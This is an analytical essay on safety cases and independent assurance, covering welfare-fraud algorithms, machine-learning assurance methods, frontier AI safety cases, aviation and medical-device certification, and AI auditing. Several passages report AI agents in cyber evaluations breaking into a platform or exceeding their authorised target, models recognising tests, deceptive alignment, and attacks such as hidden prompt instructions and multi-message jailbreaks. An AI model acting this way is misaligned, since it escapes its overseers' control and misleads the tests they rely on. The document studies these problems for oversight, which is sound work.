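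The harm from 98,000 false alarms depends on what happens to a flagged person. If an official checks the file, the false alarms take up staff time. If the agency stops payments before investigating, 98,000 honest people temporarily lose their income. When the hospital shuttle brakes for a plastic bag, it jolts its passengers, and its developer will accept some false stops to avoid hitting a person. In a benefits office, the false alarm can be the main harm. Aviation's severity classes help little here because they rank the effects of a single failure on one aircraft and have no category for moderate harm to 98,000 people. An assessment therefore has to combine the error rate among honest people, the number of people screened and the consequence of a flag.

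### What auditors found at the US tax agency

An agency can do that arithmetic only if someone has measured the errors and kept the results. In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, a watchdog within the US Treasury, reported on five uses of AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). All five help the agency choose its work. They count as high-impact under the White House memorandum, so the IRS should have assessed them.

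Two of the five IRS AI use cases had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov (2026), and the IRS had assessed the other three under older guidance. For four of the five, the auditors found no record of data-quality testing. IRS staff said their teams had checked the data and considered it fit for use. That may well be true, but nobody else can repeat or challenge a check that left no record. The managers agreed that better records would help but, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, had not made them a priority.

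The data also had a known limit. They came from a warehouse of copied tax records, whose own web page advises against using it in place of the source systems for operational decisions. A safety case would list this operating condition beside the claim it limits. An adequate impact assessment would have had to explain why selecting taxpayers' returns was an exception.

All five were in use when the memorandum's April 2026 deadline passed. In July, IRS managers said they were still waiting for the Treasury to tell them how to carry out the memorandum. The IRS adopted standard data checks that month and promised to finish the assessments by November.

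Five uses out of an inventory of 225 are too few to judge the whole agency, and missing paperwork does not prove that any taxpayer was harmed. But the inventory is also incomplete. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that it omitted several AI tools that officials said were helping to build criminal cases. A requirement to assess every high-impact use has no effect on unlisted uses.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

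Amsterdam did far more than any of these agencies before it relied on a program. Its welfare office wanted to identify the benefit applications that most needed investigation, hoping to investigate fewer people and treat them more fairly than its staff did. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published the details in 2025, after the city gave them access to the model and its test results.

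The developers followed most of the expert advice on fair algorithms. The model, called Smart Check, used 15 characteristics of an applicant and left out sex, age and nationality. It was a type of model whose workings staff can inspect. The city consulted outside experts and a council that represents people on benefits. When tests showed that the model wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others, the developers corrected it by reweighting the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less until the error rates came closer together.

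In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on real applications for three months, alongside its caseworkers. The model did worse than in the earlier tests. It would have sent more people for investigation and was no better than the caseworkers at choosing them. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Some of that reversal may be chance, because three months of applications from one city form small groups when divided by nationality and sex. The city ended the project later that year, after spending roughly half a million euros.

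The city's defenders can argue that the assessment succeeded by leading to the project's cancellation, just as a brake test succeeds when it finds faulty brakes. Officials stopped the program when the trial results were poor, before it became the normal way to handle applications, even though they had spent money on it and risked their reputations. Robodebt's managers had far clearer warnings and carried on for years.

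Critics reply that the steps before the trial had all wrongly suggested that the program was ready. The documents were in order, the model was open to inspection and the corrected error rates looked acceptable, so a city that skipped the trial would have deployed a program that did not work. The council of benefit recipients had also objected to the whole idea, because its members did not want the city to treat applicants as suspects at all. Measuring the model's errors could not resolve that objection, which the city considered before going ahead.

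Each side is right about a different stage. The paper assessment failed to predict how the model would behave, much as Kalra and Paddock would expect of test-driving alone, and the live trial revealed this cheaply. The trial was informative because the city compared the program with its own staff on the same applications. Australia's health department never did this with the final version of its program. But a trial compares a program only with the existing way of doing the same task. It could show Amsterdam that Smart Check was no better at finding suspicious applicants, but not whether the city should look for them in this way. That was a question for its elected politicians, and the people on the council had asked it before the developers built the model.

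## Safety arguments for machine learning and general-purpose AI

Smart Check chose which applicants Amsterdam's welfare office would investigate, using a rule that nobody at the office had written. A training program derived the rule from past cases, so the developers could inspect it and still be surprised by how it treated new applicants. Most programs that recognise images or understand speech are also made this way, by machine learning. The developer chooses a type of model and a measure of success, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model scores well on a large set of examples.

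Engineers can check ordinary software against a written requirement. Nobody can write a complete requirement for recognising a person, because no list of pixel patterns covers every way a person can look. Developers instead train a model on examples. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that developers find it appealing not to have to specify the task completely, but that this makes it hard to show that a model can handle rare events such as accidents.

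Flaws in a model's training data can cause it to fail. Men made up 93.6 per cent of the patients in the data used to develop one DeepMind program for detecting acute kidney failure, so its reported accuracy may not hold for women. Wrong labels also cause errors. A program that reads eye scans made 30 per cent fewer errors once three specialists resolved their disagreements about each label instead of taking a majority vote. Models are also harder to repair than ordinary software, where a programmer can correct the faulty line. If a developer adds a failed example to the training data, the model may learn only that example and keep the general weakness.

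The developer of a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, doesn't know what people will use it for. Training may reward the model only for predicting the next word, and the developer finds out afterwards what else it can do. Its behaviour also depends on the instructions, tools and documents that others give it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) warns that the risks of the most capable models, and of the systems built on them, may be difficult to anticipate fully. Khlaaf argued in 2023 that nobody could assess the risks of general models without defined operating conditions, because they had too many possible applications.

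### AMLAS on a pedestrian detector

AMLAS, the University of York's method for learned components, applies to a model with a defined job inside a larger system. It has six stages, shown here for a camera-based pedestrian detector. The examples for the first five stages come mostly from the AMLAS guidance.

| Stage | What the developer does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Takes a requirement from the safety analysis of the whole vehicle: 50 metres before a crossing, identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions | The requirement, with descriptions of the vehicle, its surroundings and the detector's role |
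| Requirements | Turns it into targets: detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and place them within 5 pixels, in all expected light and whatever their pose | Expert review, or simulation of a detector that just meets the targets |
| Data | Specifies and collects images, from a camera placed as it will be on the vehicle, at all times of day | Three separate sets of images, a log of how the team made them, checks against the specification |
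| Learning | Trains several candidate models and compares them on images kept out of training | Log of design decisions, test results |
| Verification | Has independent testers look for failures with images the developers have never seen | Test results, and a log showing how the images stayed hidden |
| Deployment | Installs the model in the vehicle and tests them together | Results in realistic scenarios, log of erroneous behaviour |

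Each stage also produces a branch of the safety case, and a bad result at one stage can send the developer back to an earlier one.

The hardest step is turning the vehicle's requirement into a number. Suppose the shuttle's detector finds 93 per cent of the people in any single image, and the shuttle fails to brake only if the detector misses someone in three images running. If the misses are independent, that happens with probability

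0.07 × 0.07 × 0.07 ≈ 0.0003

or about once in 3,000, comfortably within the developer's limit of once in 1,000. But if the training images contained nobody in a wheelchair, the detector may miss a wheelchair user in all three images for the same reason. The average of 0.93 could still be correct.

The data stage is meant to catch such gaps. The guidance works through a program that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction:

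43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations

A check of the images might find no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Few developers can fill every gap, so they must explain why the remaining ones are acceptable. People still choose which dimensions to check, and the ones in this example don't include graffiti.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) carried out what they believe was the first comprehensive trial of AMLAS by outsiders. They built a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator, followed all six stages, and published the software with its complete safety case. AMLAS requires 34 pieces of evidence, and the safety case was large even though they had kept the operating conditions minimal. They concluded that simulated images are especially weak as examples of scenes *without* a pedestrian, presumably because a simulator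 contains few of the odd objects a camera could mistake for one. They also found that the formula for choosing among candidate models determines important trade-offs, such as the one between missed pedestrians and false alarms, so the whole team has to agree on it.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital example in which the method changed a system's design. A program had learned to recommend drug doses for patients with sepsis, and the hazard was a sudden large change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. Clinicians had made such changes in 3 per cent of cases, but the program recommended them in 35 per cent. After the developers added a penalty for large changes and retrained the program, its rate fell to 8 per cent, still more than double the clinicians' rate. These figures cover only the program's recommendations,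 and no patients were treated on its advice.

AMLAS assumes that the requirements for the whole vehicle are right, so a detector could pass every stage and the shuttle that uses it could still block an ambulance.

### Arguments for whole AI systems

York's BIG argument is meant to connect the component to everything around it. The initials stand for balanced, integrated and grounded, and the safety case has four linked parts:

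- The ethical argument covers who benefits, who bears the risk and whether people keep control over their own lives. Its central claim is that the distribution is fair to everyone affected.
- The system argument covers hazards of the whole system, both within its operating conditions and when it leaves them.
- The argument for a purpose-specific model follows AMLAS.
- The argument for a general-purpose model covers dangerous abilities and the measures that control them.

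One worked example is a satellite that detects wildfires. The analysts started with two hazards at the level of the emergency services, missing a fire and sending a crew to a fire that doesn't exist. From these they derived requirements for the learned detector and the system around it, such as identifying 95 per cent of the active fires in the satellite's images and raising no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. An assessor can therefore trace a figure in the detector's test report back to the harm that the requirement is meant to prevent.

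The ethical part is the main addition for systems that decide about people. It includes the claim that no group bears risk without getting any benefit. An agency that stops payments to everyone its fraud program flags would have to argue that the honest claimants among them also benefit. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning such principles into testable requirements. They also call urgently for case studies on real systems, since their argument is so far a pattern with illustrations.

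Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer building blocks for safety cases in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. The researchers, most of them at Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 studies and found three recurring faults. Many safety cases include the claim that a system is "no worse" than another but omit whether anyone has shown that the other is safe. Many describe tests but not how independent, recent or repeatable they were. At most a tenth of the studies connect the claims to monitoring after release, although models often change once in use.

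Their template makes the author state what those studies left out: the comparison or threshold, the standard the evidence has to meet, and the events that require a fresh check. An author might claim that a system is safe for authorised employees who give it only text from internal sources. That claim lapses if someone later connects the system to the internet. The template suits an organisation that builds on another company's model, because the model may change without the organisation's knowledge.

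The fault in "no worse" claims matters most when releases are frequent. Suppose a developer accepts each new version if its rate of harmful errors is at most 5 per cent above the last one's. After ten versions, the rate could be 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times the original, even though every version passed. Developers can prevent this by comparing each version with the original or with a fixed limit. The template shows which comparison the developer chose, but not whether the choice was good.

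### The dispute over frontier models

Since 2024, researchers at AI companies, Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere have been sketching safety cases for frontier models. Most of these concern catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or works against its developers. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the same York tradition as AMLAS, argue that the new work uses the term "safety case" but omits much of the method.

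Feakins and colleagues mainly object that the argument begins too late. The sketches start with a finished model and explain why releasing it would be acceptable, mostly because tests found nothing bad. An aircraft, Feakins and colleagues reply, is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the argument. The equivalent decisions for a language model include which texts to leave out of the training data and whether to build a model whose reasoning people can't read.

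The critics also find no proper search for hazards. One influential paper counts only harm on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, which leaves unclear whether a model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard before it could do that much damage. Another paper supports a claim about cyberattacks with test results but doesn't explain how the results support the claim. A third suggests that arguments from a company's safety culture suit only less capable systems, whereas the critics think culture matters more as systems become more capable. Defenders justify the new work by the record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation, but the critics think that record doesn't justify the work if it uses none of those industries' methods.

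Feakins and colleagues then rework the example. Their top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They place two hazardous events under it: the model gives people the ability to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the model behaves well under observation while pursuing other aims ("deceptive alignment"). Each event needs controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each. For weapons, the developer would start from the cause, the relevant science in the training data. The developer can't remove all of it at that scale, so it trains the model to refuse, accepts that this training is imperfect, and adds further safeguards. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as a model that flatters its users more.

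Supporters of the newer approach can reasonably reply that Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in one of its founding papers, chose to focus on deployment decisions and said that others could adapt the framework to decisions about training. The comparison with aircraft also has limits. An engineer can explain why a second hydraulic line makes a failure less likely, but nobody can yet trace a language model's behaviour back to its training choices with similar confidence, so the safety argument has to rely more on how the model behaves in tests. Lee and colleagues see the field moving from justifying a design to justifying behaviour. Even Habli, who co-wrote the critique, and colleagues call the work on dangerous capabilities essential, because some abilities are worrying whatever the model's eventual use.

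The critics are right about timing, since a safety case started after training can't influence the training. Their own version is less of an improvement as proof of safety, because it draws its evidence from existing research on frontier models and is an illustration, not a case for any particular model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to both versions. Like Leveson, he thinks asking researchers to argue for safety will bias them, and he would have companies report the risks they find instead.

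### Three arguments and their weak points

Developers mostly rely on a mix of three claims: that the model can't do the dangerous thing, that safeguards would stop it, and that the model is disposed to behave well.

The simplest safety argument is that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If it fails at every step of planning a cyberattack, it doesn't matter who uses it. But testers may miss an ability that a more patient user finds, or that appears once the model has better tools. The argument also becomes false as models improve. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, its top rating for cyber ability. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model found unknown vulnerabilities in one assessment and combined them to break out of a browser's protective sandbox. OpenAI therefore can't argue that Astra is unable to carry out serious attacks.

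The remaining argument rests on safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers that look for abuse, and later tries to detect people who got through. These layers help most if they fail for different reasons, but a request that disguises its purpose may get past both the model and the classifier. The evidence comes from people paid to attack the system, and it shows what they couldn't do in the time they had. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) adds that an attacker can spread a harmful goal over many innocent-looking messages, so a model that passes tests of single messages may fail in a long conversation. Attackers can also hide instructions in a document or web page that the model reads, because many systems don't reliably distinguish information from commands.

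The third claim, about disposition, matters most when the model acts by itself. In July 2026 agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra did so 0 per cent of the time. However, by the formula used for driverless cars, even 300 clean runs would be compatible with a failure rate of one in a hundred, and agents may carry out millions of tasks. Some models also show signs of recognising tests, which weakens such evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) advises readers to weigh Astra's clean results against such findings. Forkast, a news site, reports that the safety lab Apollo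 Research found such signs in 41.1 per cent of samples at high reasoning effort.

A well-aligned model can still do harm if its instructions are wrong. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe if it meets its designers' intentions, whereas safety engineers also ask what harm those intentions could cause. The Robodebt program, for example, worked as its designers intended and still caused harm.

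### What companies have published

In 2025 and 2026, companies published frameworks, system cards and risk reports for real models, but only a few documents that resemble a safety case. In a framework, a company states which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do when a model develops them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites frameworks from companies including Amazon, Cohere, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic and Google DeepMind made safety cases part of theirs. A system card is released with a model and describes its tests and safeguards. According to Feakins and colleagues, these cards contain parts of a risk assessment but leave the argument implicit.

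Many of the published claims compare a new model with an older one. Anthropic described the rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Mythos 5, launched in June 2026, as low and similar to that of its earlier Opus 4.8. OpenAI called Astra significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios. Such comparisons are useful to someone already using the older model, but they support a claim of acceptable safety only if there was a sound argument that the older model was safe.

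Anthropic has gone furthest towards a written safety argument. In 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk that one of its deployed models might sabotage the company's work. The report described the ways this could happen and gave reasons for thinking each unlikely. Later reports have also included bad news, which suggests that Anthropic does not write them only to reassure. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Anthropic did not publish probabilities for these terms, so outsiders can see that the estimate rose but not by how much.

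OpenAI has disclosed that it paused a large training run in connection with new safety and security requirements and restarted it on 28 August 2026. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to include decisions of this kind. A through-life safety case would state what evidence justified the restart.

The frameworks began as voluntary commitments but now have some legal backing. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Companies may show compliance by signing an official code of practice, which goes further than the Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, in which they justify why its risks are acceptable and name conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This makes the report close to a safety case with its assumptions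 stated. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

Unlike the operator of a North Sea platform, a developer in Europe or California can release a model before an official accepts its safety argument, though the authorities can act against the developer afterwards.

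## Who checks the assessment

Making an official read a safety argument before release adds little protection if the official can't follow it or doesn't dare to reject it. A check works only if the checker recognises a fault and then insists that someone deal with it, so

chance that a check stops a fault = *c* × *i*

where *c* is the chance that the checker recognises the fault and *i* the chance that the checker then insists. Suppose one of the developer's own engineers would spot 80 per cent of serious faults but, with a manager waiting for a signature, would press the point only half the time. That check stops 40 per cent of them. An outsider who spots only 40 per cent and always insists does equally well. More training would do little for the engineer, and protection from managers would do nothing for the outsider. QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod's safety case without reading it, so its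 *c* was zero and its independence made no difference.

### Engineers who work for the maker and sign for the regulator

For more than 50 years, the FAA has let manufacturers' employees do part of its work. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a whole company, and the company forms a unit of its own employees to act for the FAA. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, these employees were called authorized representatives. Boeing's design engineers had to show that a part met a rule, and a representative, also a Boeing employee, decided whether they had. The FAA was then supposed to review the riskier parts of the representatives' work before it issued the type certificate.

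The case for delegation is that the people who understand a flight computer best work for the company that designs it. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the programme was meant to cover familiar, low-risk designs so that the FAA's own engineers could concentrate on new and critical ones. Authorities in other countries delegate too. For years the results looked very good, with one passenger death on US airlines from 2010 to 2018. The committee's staff think this record made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

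In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before the aircraft was approved, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87 per cent. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 employees for about 1,500 Boeing representatives. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, so each engineer would have had to oversee more than 60 people. In February 2017 three unions that represent FAA staff warned that audits after approval would rarely catch an unsafe design. They wrote that expecting a company with money at stake to always judge itself correctly "contradicts human nature". The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but they gave this warning before either 737 MAX crash.

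The committee found that Boeing's representatives learned of several important problems during the MAX's certification and raised them inside the company, but did not tell the FAA because no rule required them to. In a survey Boeing ran in November 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". The FAA had already seen signs of such pressure, and a settlement that took effect in January 2016 barred the two people at the head of Boeing's unit from advocating for the company. FAA managers also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. The committee's staff examined only Boeing's unit, so their findings can't show whether representatives at other manufacturers face the same pressure.

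Other evidence points to regulators' lack of knowledge. In January 2013 the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 after its new lithium batteries caught fire. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's safety assessment had left out the worst effects of such a fire, and that the FAA's reviewers had missed the omission. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA commissioned to review the MAX, concluded that extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator stays closely involved. But it found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate.

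Congress passed a law in December 2020 to address both weaknesses. The FAA now has to approve each representative itself. Before it delegates work on a critical design feature, it must check the maker's assumptions about how pilots will react. It can also fine managers who interfere with representatives. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit to give managers fewer opportunities to retaliate, though some remained. Boeing still employs the representatives, so the law can reduce the pressure on them but not eliminate it.

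### A certifier the maker pays

In the EU, medical device makers pay the notified bodies that certify their products. This arrangement spares each government from employing specialists in everything from hip joints to brain-scan software, and a certifier can learn from the products of dozens of makers. A maker can't fire the certifier's staff, but it can switch to another certifier.

Several hundred thousand women received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system and examined its design file, which named an approved medical gel. But PIP filled most of the implants with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that the implants ruptured unusually often. A court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years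 in prison.

TÜV Rheinland announced all eight of its visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008. Employees later described hiding the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. In those years TÜV did not examine PIP's business records or have any implants tested. TÜV maintains that PIP deceived it, which is certainly true.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV, and her case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In 2017 the court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages. Schmitt lost in Germany, but in 2021 appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris held TÜV negligent. The French litigation focused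 largely on PIP's purchases of approved gel, which were far too small for the number of implants it sold.

TÜV failed to recognise the fraud at PIP because it looked only at what PIP had prepared for it. It didn't need rare expertise to look further, since comparing purchases with sales is ordinary bookkeeping, and no court found that it knew of the fraud and kept quiet. The case is often cited as proof that a certifier can't be independent of a client who pays it. The fee may have discouraged TÜV from looking further, but that is a guess about motives. The EU's 2017 regulation addresses the limited inspection by requiring notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product, though the maker still chooses and pays the notified body.

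### A safety case nobody has to submit

Under the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill from the Ohio Republican Bob Latta, nobody outside the company would have to check the assessment at all. The text, as given in Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), forbids manufacturers to sell an automated driving system without first developing a safety case. The safety case must support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. It must include:

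- the hardware, software and backup systems;
- the operating conditions;
- every hazard analysis the engineers used;
- the manufacturer's own criteria for acceptable performance;
- how the vehicle responds to people on foot, emergency vehicles and school buses.

The bill would give NHTSA until 30 September 2027 to write a standard requiring a safety case for each version of the system. The manufacturer would hand over the safety case only on request. The bill has no equivalent of the independent review in the UN rules.

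The bill would also limit states' powers. No state could ban the sale of a vehicle whose maker had developed a safety case, even if no official had read it. Nor could a state require the maker to report serious crashes to it. States would keep their powers over traffic law, registration and insurance, and victims could still sue. It is unclear how far states could still require operating permits, as California does.

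Supporters can make a reasonable case for this. NHTSA doesn't have the staff to read a safety case for every software release, and a company has a reason to write the document carefully if it knows a regulator or a court may demand it. The bill would extend NHTSA's civil penalties to the new duties. Manufacturers would also have to report their driverless mileage every quarter, as the insurers' researchers have asked, but only for five years. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that an industry group representing Waymo and others had pushed for the bill while unions resisted it. Gus Bilirakis, who chairs the subcommittee that considered the bill, argued that the vehicles would save lives by reducing human error.

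Brooks (2026), of the Center for Auto Safety, told the subcommittee in January of "grave concerns" about the "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority", besides objecting that companies would not routinely submit their safety cases. Truck drivers have worries of their own. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association sees possible benefits in driverless trucks but also raises questions about road safety and jobs, according to Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?*

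The nearest American precedent is discouraging. In 2017 NHTSA invited developers to publish safety self-assessments, which it did not review for approval. Uber had not published one when its test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. After investigating the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended in 2019 that NHTSA require the reports and evaluate them. The SELF DRIVE Act would require the reports but let NHTSA decide whether to evaluate them.

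The subcommittee sent the bill to the full committee in February by a vote of 12 to 11, and it has gone no further. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, though she said she expected a bipartisan law eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). In May the full committee passed a wider vehicle safety bill without any major provisions on driverless vehicles (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*).

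That month another committee approved a highway bill by 62 votes to 2. It would require makers of driverless trucks to demonstrate, in a safety case, that their trucks are at least as safe as trucks with human drivers. This test is stricter than the SELF DRIVE Act's because the manufacturer doesn't choose the comparison. But the highway bill never reached the House floor, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026). Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027, when a new Congress convenes with a Democratic majority in the House. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the transport committee, has said he won't start from scratch on the highway bill, according to Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026). Latta's bill would need a new sponsor or reintroduction, and probably changes to win Democratic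 votes.

### Auditors for AI companies

Outside checks on AI companies are newer and mostly voluntary. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed in January that private auditors with access to confidential information should verify what the companies claim about safety and security, and judge their practices against outside standards. They compare this with financial auditing, in which private firms do the work and public authorities set the rules and punish negligence. Because a clean result from a brief audit can mean very little, they define four levels of assurance:

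| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks; can query several versions of one system and read some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Anything the company conceals | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, staff interviews, full safety cases | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
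| 3, high | Years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques nobody yet knows | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends Level 1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and Level 2 soon for the most advanced ones. It counts a review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report by METR, an independent evaluator, among the first Level 1 audits. Levels 3 and 4 need techniques that did not yet exist in January. PIP would easily have passed a Level 1 audit, because auditors at that level largely take the company's statements at face value.

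At every level, the auditors would examine the company as well as the model. A company may have a well-controlled public product while its own staff use a riskier version, so an auditor who examined only the product could assess it correctly and still misjudge the danger. The auditors' conclusions would also expire when the facts behind them changed.

Brundage and colleagues set several conditions for auditor independence. The lead auditor may not own shares in the company, and anyone else on the audit must disclose any they own. The fee may not depend on the result, and the audit firm should not sell consulting to the same client. People who move between auditors and AI companies should first observe a waiting period. Contracts should follow standard terms so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. An oversight body with government backing would inspect the auditors and could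 bar them from auditing.

One of the proposal's conditions may be impossible to meet for now. Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. A firm whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to stay under 15 per cent, and there may be too few frontier developers to give several audit firms seven each. The proposal therefore suggests that a higher limit may be necessary, and calls for urgent research into other sources of payment, such as insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator. At Level 3 and above, the money would have to come from someone other than the audited company.

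Brundage leads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits, and some other contributors work for evaluators that could carry them out. They still acknowledge that evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access to the next model, which gives evaluators a reason to soften a finding even if nobody pays them for it.

### Whether outsiders know enough

The main objection to outside checks is that the outsiders can't do the job. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people worldwide specialise in evaluating the safety of frontier AI. They want private auditors because they doubt that governments can match private salaries or keep up with the technology. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires outside evaluation only if a company can find qualified evaluators. Anyone who knows these systems well has probably worked for one of the developers or owns shares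 in one, so a strict rule on independence could exclude the people with the highest *c*.

Money and legal powers can reduce the shortage, as they did for Britain's offshore regulator after Piper Alpha. Outsiders can also find weaknesses that very good in-house teams have missed, which is why companies hire penetration testers to break into their own computer systems.

Preventing some of the failures would also have taken little expertise. An assessor could have compared PIP's gel purchases with its sales, or Boeing's analysis of MCAS with the finished aircraft, if the company handed over the documents.

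Investigators can tell a lack of independence from a lack of competence by asking what the checker knew before the harm. Boeing's representatives knew of problems and told only their employer, which suggests a lack of independence. The FAA's reviewers had the 787 battery assessment and missed what it omitted, which suggests a lack of competence. The expert teams that assessed the same ammonia store had no stake in the answer, yet their estimates differed widely, so independence alone did not make their figures reliable. The direction of a checker's errors is also a clue, because lack of skill is unlikely to explain errors that nearly always favour the client.

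The cleanest test changes auditors' incentives but not their skills. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports such a test in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

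When factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Under a new arrangement, in which factories no longer chose or paid them, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then cut their pollution. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference did not come from better auditors.

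The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the lottery, the central fee or the repeat measurements. Judging a safety case is also harder than measuring smoke, because even an honest auditor may have no instrument to rely on. Still, the experiment provides much stronger evidence than any accident inquiry that who chooses and pays the checker affects the result. A regulator could copy it by having notified bodies and AI auditors draw their clients by lot from those they are qualified to assess, and having a second team repeat a sample of the work.

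## What operators are told about the risks

Many hazards in an approved assessment count as controlled only because the assessors assume an operator will act. A shuttle's computer brakes by itself when a person steps out, so the supervisor doesn't need to know how. But when fog halts the shuttle in a junction, the safety argument holds only if the supervisor moves it within fifteen seconds. If the developer never mentions that limit, the supervisor may finish a phone call first. Operators therefore need to be told about at least the hazards that depend on them, including what can go wrong, how it will look from their seat, what they should do and how fast. They should also be told because they are the people most likely to notice that an assumption about them is wrong.

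### What Boeing told airlines and pilots

Boeing told one airline about MCAS, the software that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down before both crashes. In July 2014, it gave Southwest Airlines a 75-page presentation on pilot training that included two slides on the system's first, milder version. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that this information never reached Southwest's pilots, and that Boeing later had references to MCAS removed from its documents for airlines.

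On 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, which also worked at low speeds. A few hours later Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let the company delete MCAS from the flight crew manual. He wrote that it was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and worked only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew of the redesign, so he may have believed what he wrote.

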